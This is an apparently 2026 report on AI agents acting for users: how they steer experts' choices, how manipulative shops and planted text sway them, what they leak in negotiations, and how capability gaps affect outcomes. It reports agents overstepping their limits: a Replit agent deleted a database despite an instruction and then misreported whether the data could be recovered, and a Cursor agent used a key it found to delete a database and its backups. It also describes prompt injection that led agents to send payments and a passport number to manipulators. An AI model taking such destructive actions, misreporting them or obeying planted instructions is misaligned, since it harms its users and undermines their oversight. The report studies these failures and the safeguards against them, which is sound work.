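A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, not to alter the data, and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

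On the first four decisions, the analysts agreed with the coin 86% of the time. They would have agreed with it about half the time if the agent had had no influence. Analysts were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%).

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant. By then, however, the earlier decisions had already strongly influenced the recommendation. In an unplanned analysis, the agent's four earlier leanings alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

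Suppose, for example, that a programme raises a farm's yield by 10% and its costs by 20%. The programme is a success when measured by yield per hectare, but yield per dollar falls by about 8%. A manager who approves only the final recommendation would find no error in either analysis, and would never learn that choosing the other measure at the start could have reversed the recommendation.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick reports that nobody suspected the agent's opinions had come from someone else. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

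In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a side. Many of these analysts probably had no opinion yet, and taking an adviser's suggestion is a sensible way to save time when two options are equally sound. But when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or simply went along.

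Without needing to deceive anyone, the agent argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other. The analysts seldom made up for this omission, and in 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Human experts are also bad at noticing what has influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement. So asking users how much they relied on an AI agent is a poor way to find out.

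The trial probably overstates how strongly an ordinary agent steers its user, because the researchers told this one to take a side. It also used only one task, with artificial data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which makes it harder to pick a flattering method later, but they did so after 17 participants had started.

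Agents without such orders also have leanings. When the researchers gave an agent no side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips at least spread the analysts across both options, whereas an ordinary agent would push them all the same way. Ten teams could study the same programme with the same agent, reach the same answer and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Giving every team an equally good agent would not prevent this if the agents shared a leaning.

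The trial also makes it harder to say who is in charge of ordinary work with agents. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work and the expert still decides what matters. Data from real coding sessions seem to support this. Anthropic used a classifier to attribute each decision to the user or to Claude, and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. But this method might well attribute a decision to an analyst who had heard only the case for yield per hectare before telling the agent to use it.

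### Agents that deleted their users' data

In both experiments, the agents stayed within the job they had. Outside the laboratory, some have gone well beyond it.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent could change the live database, and Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without his permission. It deleted the database anyway, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Nothing in the software enforced his instruction, which existed only as text in the conversation.

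A 2026 case also involved access that nobody had meant to give. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent from the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus, that was doing a routine task in April for a startup called PocketOS. The agent had access to the company's code, where it found a key to other systems. It used the key to delete the live database and the backups. When asked to explain, the agent reportedly wrote that it had broken explicit rules, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. PocketOS had in effect given the agent far more authority than the task needed by leaving the key where the agent would read it.

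Access was also the problem at the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a reality competition. In October 2026, an AI agent with access to the production server reportedly wiped a finished season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reports that the production lost hundreds of days of work and had to delay the premiere.

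Some of these deletions happened so fast that people could hardly have stepped in. The one at PocketOS took nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker, so these three cases were not isolated. Cyera sells protection against such failures, which gives it a reason to look hard for them. The count can't be used to estimate how risky agents are, because nobody knows how many similar jobs agents finished safely.

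None of the three losses required a rival with a better agent or large numbers of other agents. The PocketOS agent ran on one of the most capable models then on sale, so giving everyone an equally good agent would not have saved the database.

### How much time does checking take?

Delegation can save a lot of time. MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes a platform that can cut the time farmers and food buyers need to reach a deal from days to 22 seconds. If a farmer has to approve the deal and doesn't look at the phone for an hour, the deal still takes far less time than before, but almost all of that hour is spent waiting for the farmer.

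Anthropic's own staff have trouble checking everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with employees put in six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading all of the agents' output would take even non-technical employees half their working week. About 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

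Anthropic's employees now spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than twice the share of a year earlier, according to a company report covered in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Outside researchers cited in the article questioned the company's motives for publishing the report shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic says that its staff still produce more code and close more sales per person than before. If so, supervising the agents takes less time than they save.

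### When should an agent ask?

More questions would address the main weakness in Project Swap. A question's value depends on how much it reduces the chance of a mistake and how much the mistake would cost. Suppose a wrong purchase costs the user $20 in postage and trouble, and the minute it takes to answer a question is worth 50 cents. A first question about size that cuts the chance of a mistake from 30% to 20% saves $2 on average, so the agent should ask it. A later question that cuts the chance from 5% to 4% saves only 20 cents, so the agent shouldn't ask it. If a mistake would cost $2,000, the later question would save $20 and be worth asking.

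An agent has to estimate these figures and may get them wrong. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice.

The trial with analysts suggests that how an agent words such a choice matters as much as when it raises it. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask what the user thinks before offering an opinion. Turner would add this to the standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of a job, so that it always points out such choices and explains why a competent analyst might decide differently. Four such pauses in an hour's work would not take long. These are still proposals, and a user in a hurry might skip the second argument.

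### What do approval steps catch?

Approval steps are already common. According to gu-log's summary of Anthropic's figures, 80% of agents' actions have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, and 73% have some human involvement. These figures don't measure how carefully people checked the actions.

Suppose a user delegates 20 purchases a week that would each take 15 minutes, or five hours in total. If approving each one takes a minute, the user still saves four hours and 40 minutes. A minute is enough to notice a wrong size or a strange price, but judging whether the agent chose well means redoing part of the search. If that takes ten minutes per purchase, the saving shrinks to an hour and 40 minutes, and a user whose time is valuable will probably go back to one-minute checks.

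Slower review may also fail. The analysts spent an hour with the agent, far longer than a shopper spends at a checkout, and its leaning still decided most of their choices. An approval step works best against mistakes that are obvious once somebody looks, and is least useful when either choice looks reasonable.

### Limits on money and access

A spending limit takes almost no attention once the user has set it, but it only caps the loss from a bad purchase and doesn't help the agent choose a better one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where every agent had $100 to spend, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

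A cap of $50 per purchase would still allow 40 purchases of $49, or $1,960 in total, so the user also needs a weekly cap. The user can then combine limits with approvals. If 16 of the 20 weekly purchases cost less than $50, the agent could make those alone within a weekly cap of $200 and ask about the other four. Approvals would take the user four minutes a week instead of 20, and the user could lose at most $200 on purchases they never saw. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots don't yet offer this, because they ask about every purchase.

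A spending limit would not have helped Lemkin or PocketOS, because deleting a database doesn't involve a purchase. The equivalent safeguard is a limit on access. A company can give an agent a copy of the data to work on, or a key that lets it read but not delete, and keep the backups somewhere the agent can't reach. Setting this up takes time once, rather than a minute for every action. The drawback is that a person has to do the deleting when something does need to be deleted.

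A company could instead let the agent delete things but require approval for any action that can't be undone. This works only if something other than the agent enforces the rule. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy wouldn't know it needed approval, and one that ignores an order to stop might also ignore the approval rule. The database software can block the command in both cases. At PocketOS, nobody could have intervened within nine seconds, but a key without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion.

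## Can sellers, platforms and attackers steer a person's agent?

Agents have bought the wrong thing and deleted databases even when no one was trying to mislead them. In a real market, sellers want agents to choose their products, platforms earn money from advertising, and criminals want payments, so all three have reasons to steer them. Reuters reported in September 2026 that retailers were racing to influence chatbots' recommendations. Most measurements of such influence come from simulated shops. Many models can be swayed there, though newer ones are less susceptible.

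### A market with agents on both sides

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated market they built at Microsoft. In one version, agents for 100 customers looked for a meal among 300 Mexican restaurants, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched, asked restaurants about prices and amenities, received offers and paid for one. In another version, the sellers were contractors.

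The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of its items, and any other order was worth nothing. If a dish costs $11 on average, a qualifying order is worth $22, so a customer who pays $10 for it gains $12. If the restaurant lacks live music that the customer required, the customer loses the $10. Overpaying by a dollar therefore lowers the score much less than choosing a restaurant that lacks something required. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' scores.

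When a perfect search gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches and read pages of ten results. Even then, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than a simple rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and didn't ask about amenities. This supports the optimists' argument that easy communication between agents is valuable.

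Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more reasoning. Most agents contacted only a few restaurants, however many they were shown. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but wider contact was not associated with better results. People use agents partly to consider more options than they have time for, and most of these agents did not do that.

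### Fast replies beat good offers

Bansal and colleagues suspect that welfare fell partly because agents accept early offers. In a separate test, agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Replying first usually gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The advantage was smallest with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the model chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business's place in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices.

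Suppose three suitable restaurants charge $10, $12 and $14, and each is equally likely to reply first. An agent that waits for all three offers pays $10, while one that takes the first pays $12 on average. When agents take the first offer, the most expensive restaurant can win more orders by buying faster software instead of cutting its price. Giving every customer the same agent would not help if that agent always took the first offer. A marketplace could end the race to reply first by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together.

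### False claims and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some made up awards or happy customers, or spread scare stories about competitors. Others tried prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent that reads it will treat it as an instruction.

| Model | Invented awards, popularity and scare stories | Prompt injection |
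|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Some extra payments to the manipulator | Often sent all payments to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, two smaller models | More payments, especially after invented awards and popularity | Often sent all payments to the manipulator |

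Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best, but it was also one of the models most likely to accept the first offer. A seller may therefore make the sale by replying quickly, even if an invented award doesn't sway the model's choice.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested prompt injection in negotiations over matters such as refunds and medical bills. The 17 models, all open-weight (anyone can download and run them), followed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. In one case, an agent sent its user's passport number and home address to the other side in response to a fake compliance notice. False deadlines and invented legal limits, which often work on people, had almost no effect on how often the agents failed their users.

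Some manipulation has also worked on search assistants already in public use. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites research in which specially written web pages made these assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers tried this, the assistants recommended all their products less often. Each seller had a reason to join in, although all of them would have done better if nobody had.

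The Green Sheet, a payments industry magazine, reports a simpler fraud. The scam-detection service Ask Silver found fake websites posing as established British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. This shows that fake shops can get into an assistant's recommendations, but not how often they do or how many people have paid one.

### What makes an agent pick a product

Sellers and platforms can influence agents without lying to them. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked agents to choose a good product for a typical person, and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges.

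All three models in the main experiment preferred cheaper, better-rated products, but position and badges also affected their choices. The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for moving up a row follow from the statistical model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to the agents' choices.

| Change to the product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
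|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add the shop's "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | About 27% | About 24% | About 14% |
| Move to the top row and add a "Sponsored" label | About 25% | About 20% | About 11% |

Agents were slightly less likely to choose products labelled as advertisements, but advertisers also get a better position, which more than offsets this. The shop's own badge had a large effect on every model. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller who received the badge could raise the price by 92% without becoming less likely to make the sale. The researchers assigned the badge at random, so it was not evidence of quality, although badges can be. A real shop could use its badge to steer agents towards the products that earn it the most.

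Sellers can also adapt their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. On average, this raised the product's share of purchases by about 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

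Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, so part of the problem is that the original request was vague and left more room for other influences. Model updates can also change the agents' preferences suddenly. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row, so some sellers would have gained customers and others lost them even though no product had changed.

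### When the whole shop favours certain products

The agents in that mock shop saw only one page, whereas those in *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) could search and buy in nine simulated marketplaces, including shops, food delivery and holiday lodging. In each task, exactly one product best met the user's request. The agents tried every task in a neutral marketplace and in one that used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement, favourable ranking, late fees and claims that stock was running out. The marketplace never gave false information about a price or a feature, and an agent that looked could find everything it needed.

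Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the other. Sponsored placement reduced success the most. On its own, it cut the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the general shop from 100% to 63.3%. In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 attempts but never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48, so the better position changed what they chose as well as what they looked at.

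Newer models did better. When all eight techniques were in use and the models did little reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the best product in the general shop. GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason for longer raised that to 90%.

That improvement disappeared in a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, again with more reasoning, found the best product in 90% of attempts in the neutral version and in none of 50 attempts when the shop steered it. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's basic requirements. Stopping early is sensible when the first page is a fair sample of the shop's products, but a shop that controls the ranking can make the first page unrepresentative.

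Users can also steer these agents by accident. In some tests, the user wanted a laptop with both low weight and long battery life, and the researchers changed only which feature the request mentioned first. In these tests in the larger shop, GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the third page of results. Among the products it inspected, it usually bought the one that was best on the feature mentioned first, although the user had not ranked the features.

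Li and colleagues then built software that makes an agent write down the user's requirements before it starts, and gives it a tool for checking that it has searched enough and resolved any missing facts. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the larger shop from zero to 80%, while putting similar advice in its instructions raised it to only 13.3%. The software also made a smaller OpenAI model take 2.6 times as long in the general shop, a delay that is probably acceptable when buying a laptop but not when buying toothpaste.

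The same software helped Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model, much less, raising it from zero to 4.2% on a set of tasks in the general shop. People who rely on cheap agents may get less from such safeguards. But even if everyone had GPT-5.6 Sol, their agents would still stay on the first page without the software.

Li and colleagues call the test with all eight techniques a stress test. It does not measure how often agents choose badly on real websites, where a shop may use fewer techniques or the product it favours may also be the best one.

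### What an agent reveals about its user

A seller who knows the most a buyer will pay can charge almost exactly that. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu gave each agent a limit that it should neither cross nor reveal. Most models revealed the limit more often than they crossed it. They accepted a deal worse than the limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations and revealed the limit to the other side in 2% to 80%.

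In one negotiation, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that the customer would file a complaint if the two sides could not agree on at least $145. The provider then offered exactly $145. The agent had revealed the customer's minimum, but a user who saw only the result might well have been pleased, because the credit met that minimum and was higher than the first offer.

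Liu measured how much a user loses from such a slip, using a simple rule-based negotiator. When it kept the user's limit secret, it captured on average 70% of the gain above the limit that a faithful agent could have won. Adding one sentence that revealed the limit reduced this to zero. This is a worst case, because the other side in the test always exploited a limit it knew, and Liu notes that today's AI negotiators often fail to do so.

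About 48% of the agreements the AI models reached involved at least one breach, such as revealing private information or accepting an offer without the approval the user had required. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, got the right outcome without a breach in 75% of negotiations, compared with 92% for the rule-based negotiator. Larger models in the same family were not reliably better. Liu did not test the leading commercial models, which may perform differently.

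Software can block some of these failures. A program Liu added to check binding steps, such as accepting an offer, prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements by the one model tested. But it could not stop the agent from giving away secrets, because it did not read the agent's messages.

An agent can reveal how much its user would pay even if it never mentions a number. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), AI agents shopped for headphones on behalf of imaginary customers whose maximum price ranged from $50 to $500. Some agents received only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights and wants a reliable premium product. Others received an exact budget and an order to keep it secret. Another AI agent then read each conversation with the seller and estimated the most the customer would pay.

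Descriptions revealed much more about what customers would pay than secret budgets did. If one described customer would pay $100 more than another, the second agent's estimate was about $100 higher on average, compared with only $21 higher for secret budgets. Its individual estimates for described customers were still off by $48 on average, so it could not work out a customer's exact limit.

The result hardly changed when the researchers removed clues about the customer's job, lifestyle and finances from the conversations. The agent's questions still revealed what kind of customer it was shopping for, because an agent for a student on a tight budget asks about a $40 difference that an agent for a wealthy traveller ignores. Alavi and Nozari argue that telling the agent to keep secrets can't solve this, since it reveals the information by shopping as its user would want. A better agent could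 reveal even more because it would represent its user more faithfully.

The researchers suggest putting an anonymous intermediary between buyers and sellers, rotating the profiles that agents use, or combining many customers' requests, but each would make it harder for an agent to tailor its choices to one person. The experiment may exaggerate the risk, because the researchers wrote each profile to suggest a particular price level, and real people's requests are less tidy. It also tested only what a seller could infer and didn't measure what anyone paid. A shop that charges everyone the same posted price would have no use for the estimate in that sale.

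### When the deployer earns money from the sale

A deployer has more influence over an agent than any outside seller, because it writes the agent's standing instructions. In tests, models have favoured sponsored products when a company told them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on this with twelve models, and found that adding a user request of about thirty words or parts of words removed the effect in all of them. The exception was harmful sponsored products, where user education did not solve the problem. The request also helps only users who suspect steering, and someone who delegates a purchase to save effort may not think to add it.

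*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments in which Salvi and colleagues randomly chose which eBooks to treat as sponsored. The 2,012 participants picked sponsored books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books appeared as advertisements in ordinary search results. The researchers also compared whether participants would rather keep their book or have $1, and found no significant sign that the chatbot had left them with books they valued less. Any harm to participants was too small or too hard to measure with that test.

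There are few public examples from real products. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites the sponsored follow-up questions that Perplexity, an AI search company, once suggested to users and has reportedly phased out. Such advertising is hard to judge because a suggestion to check reviews before buying could be good advice or a way to promote a particular review site.

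According to *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI travel agents, companies usually test whether a change to the agent leads to more bookings. A booking counts as a success whether the traveller gets a better hotel or a worse one that pays a higher commission. *TourMart* found no public measurement of whether any particular live AI recommendation service left its users better or worse off.

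Outside researchers could collect some of this evidence by posing as shoppers. But *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), which audits product recommendations from the major AI companies, points out that most earlier work tested models directly rather than through the apps consumers use. Such tests can miss instructions or advertising that a deployer adds to its app. So although there is good evidence that deployers could steer their users and have reasons to, there is little evidence of how much they do.

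### What banks and regulators fear

In September 2026, six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank) published principles for shopping by AI agents. According to Reuters, they warned that agents might type customers' card details directly into websites or steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. OpenAI's wallet already addresses the first risk by keeping card details from the agent. The second concern is reasonable, but banks issue cards, so they have a commercial interest in which payment method an agent chooses.

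Gina Cass-Gottlieb, chair of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), named AI agents as a key concern for 2026 and warned that sellers might trick them into more expensive deals, according to *AI Bots Could Collude to Fix Prices and Harm Consumers*. The experiments with simulated shops support this warning, at least for the models they tested. She also feared that AI would "supercharge" scams. The ACCC had already promised in its *Recent developments in AI industry snapshot* to keep watching the market.

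Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is more concerned about the companies that deploy agents. In March 2026 it warned that agents could quietly put the interests of the companies behind them first, as reported in *UK regulator warns AI agents may exploit consumers not protect them* (2026). France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, fears that purchases will become less transparent and consumers will lose the ability to make informed choices, but it thinks it is too early to predict how the market will develop.

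The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction and to explain more about how agents decide. They also want an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). That record would help a customer who told an agent to spend less than $1,000 and ended up with a $1,200 laptop. It would help less if the agent bought an acceptable laptop from the first of 88 pages, because the purchase would appear to match the request. To reveal that kind of steering, the record would also have to include which products the agent saw, in what order, and where it stopped looking.

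## Would equal or stronger agents remove the harm?

Newer models resisted steering better in most of the simulated shops, so some harm should fade as agents improve. If a lack of ability caused all the harm, giving everyone a strong agent would end it. Researchers have tested this by setting strong agents against weak ones, to see how much harm the gap causes, and by putting strong agents on both sides, to see what harm remains.

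### A market where some people had a weaker agent

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market for second-hand goods, Project Deal, among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Each employee talked to Claude for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. A Claude agent for each employee then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on Slack, the company's messaging system. Nobody could step in or approve a purchase. Everyone had $100 to spend, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

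The market ran in four parallel versions with the same people and goods. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one all-Opus version was real, meaning that people handed over the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The participants filled in a survey before they learned which version was real or how the versions differed.

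People were randomly assigned a model, so those with Opus did not simply own better things. Some items sold under both models. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 in one version, and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another.

Across all four versions, Anthropic estimated that a seller with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than a seller with Haiku, and that a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. People with Opus also made about two more deals each.

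Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimate, probably because the two averages cover different goods. The $2.45 estimate is a better guide to what a weak agent costs a buyer.

A seller or buyer who switches from Haiku to Opus alone gets a better price, but if the two effects simply add up, the price would rise by only 23 cents when both switch. The extra deals might not cancel out, since more goods could have found a new owner. But each item could sell only once, so some of those deals may have come at the expense of people with Haiku.

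### Did the losers notice?

Survey respondents rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, so both looked balanced.

People also ranked their results from the four versions. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time if nobody had a real preference. They may not have recognised a bad price, or they may have cared less about a couple of dollars than about getting something they liked. With 28 people it is hard to tell. Users who don't notice a worse deal have no reason to switch to a better agent, so competition between providers may do little to close the gap.

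Tougher instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive haggling got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive haggling paid no less than other buyers. In the company's later Project Swap, the model also mattered more than the instructions.

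Project Deal was a small pilot. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, the sums were modest, and no businesses were trying to exploit anyone. The price estimates also cover only completed sales, so if Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the $2.68 partly reflects that rather than better haggling.

### Weak hagglers and plain mistakes

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Each of nine models bargained as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below that cost to 20% above the retail price, and the two could haggle for up to 30 rounds.

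When three weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the best hagglers, they paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from itself. When they sold to DeepSeek-R1, they took in 6.9% to 14.1% less revenue, and their profits would fall by a larger percentage. For example, a dealer who pays $25,000 for a car and sells it for $27,000 instead of $30,000 loses 10% of the revenue but 60% of the profit.

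In these simulations, the seller's choice of model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the seller used GPT-3.5, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when the buyer used GPT-3.5. A small shop with a cheap agent may therefore have more to lose from a capability gap than its customers do.

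Other losses came from an agent's own mistakes, which could hurt its user no matter who was on the other side. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. Better negotiators did not always stay within budget more reliably. OpenAI's o3 negotiated best but exceeded the budget in 2.7% of cases, while the much less successful GPT-4o-mini did so in only 0.4%.

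Several models also paid more than the retail price when they had money to spare, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it. Some weaker buyers kept haggling until the 30-round limit, long after the seller had stated a final price. Zhu and colleagues found that larger budgets generally made buyers' agents less demanding. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. A user who raises the agent's spending limit as a precaution may therefore pay a higher price.

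The models in these tests are now old, and another AI model estimated the wholesale costs. Later evidence suggests that the worst mistakes disappear as models improve. In the supply-contract tests of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, almost all the loss-making contracts came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. Pairs of the most capable models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for pairs of the least capable.

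### Identical agents, unequal shares

Two sides that use the same model can still split the surplus unequally, because a model can bargain harder in one role than in the other. When Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's leading model, negotiated supply contracts with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91% of the surplus. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did the same, the buyer got 38%.

This makes it harder to say when two agents are equally good. GPT-5.2 did better than the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles. It earned an average profit of $931 when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. But Qwen3-Max, which is highly capable, kept just 27% of the surplus when selling to the leading models from OpenAI and Google. A scheme that matches agents of similar ability would have to test them as buyers and as sellers, and against several kinds of opponent.

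The instructions in these tests also set how much value each side lost with every extra round, and both agents knew the figures. When copies of the same model negotiated, these patience settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how they split the surplus, and the model's capability for only 8%. A company can choose any patience setting, regardless of how much it actually loses from delay. However, its counterparty can do the same, and negotiations took longest when both agents were patient.

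Which side makes the first offer can determine who gains more. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) simulated bargaining over a single item between two copies of xAI's Grok 4.7. Each copy was told the other's exact limit, and they could exchange up to six messages. The seller took 98.7% of the surplus when it made the first offer, but 17.4% when the buyer did. Giving both sides a better model would not remove the advantage of going first unless the model bargained differently.

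### Why knowing more led to fewer trades

Erdogan and colleagues also tested ten models, some released only months earlier, in a simple auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent wanted to trade one item and was told to gain as much as possible for itself. The buyers submitted bids and the sellers submitted asking prices, all at the same time and only once. The auction then matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint between its two prices, until the auction reached a pair whose bid was below the asking price and stopped.

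In one condition, each agent knew its own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked, but not the others' figures. In another, every agent knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table gives the share of the possible surplus that copies of the same model achieved.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
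| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

All ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with exact information. The auction still matched the right people. If every worthwhile pair had traded, they would have achieved more than 99% of the possible surplus. The pairs failed to trade because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less.

Suppose again that an item is worth 100 to a buyer and costs a seller 60. If neither knows the other's figure, each risks losing the sale by demanding too much. The buyer might therefore bid 90 and the seller ask for 70, and they trade at 80. If they know each other's figures, each may try to take 30 of the 40 surplus, as the two stubborn agents did, and the sale fails.

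The two agents can trade at any price from 60 to 100 if both name the same one, so each has to guess what the other will name, however intelligent they are. A shared habit of naming the halfway price would solve this problem, but an agent that hopes for a slightly better price has a reason to name a different one.

Exact information did the most damage in markets where trades were worth the most. Where the least valuable worthwhile trade would have created a surplus of 35 to 50, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades with exact information. Where that trade would have created a surplus of only 2 to 8, several models completed more, perhaps because there was less to fight over.

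The problem also occurred when different models traded with each other. The researchers paired four of the models in all six combinations, with one model buying and the other selling, and exact information lowered the surplus in every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

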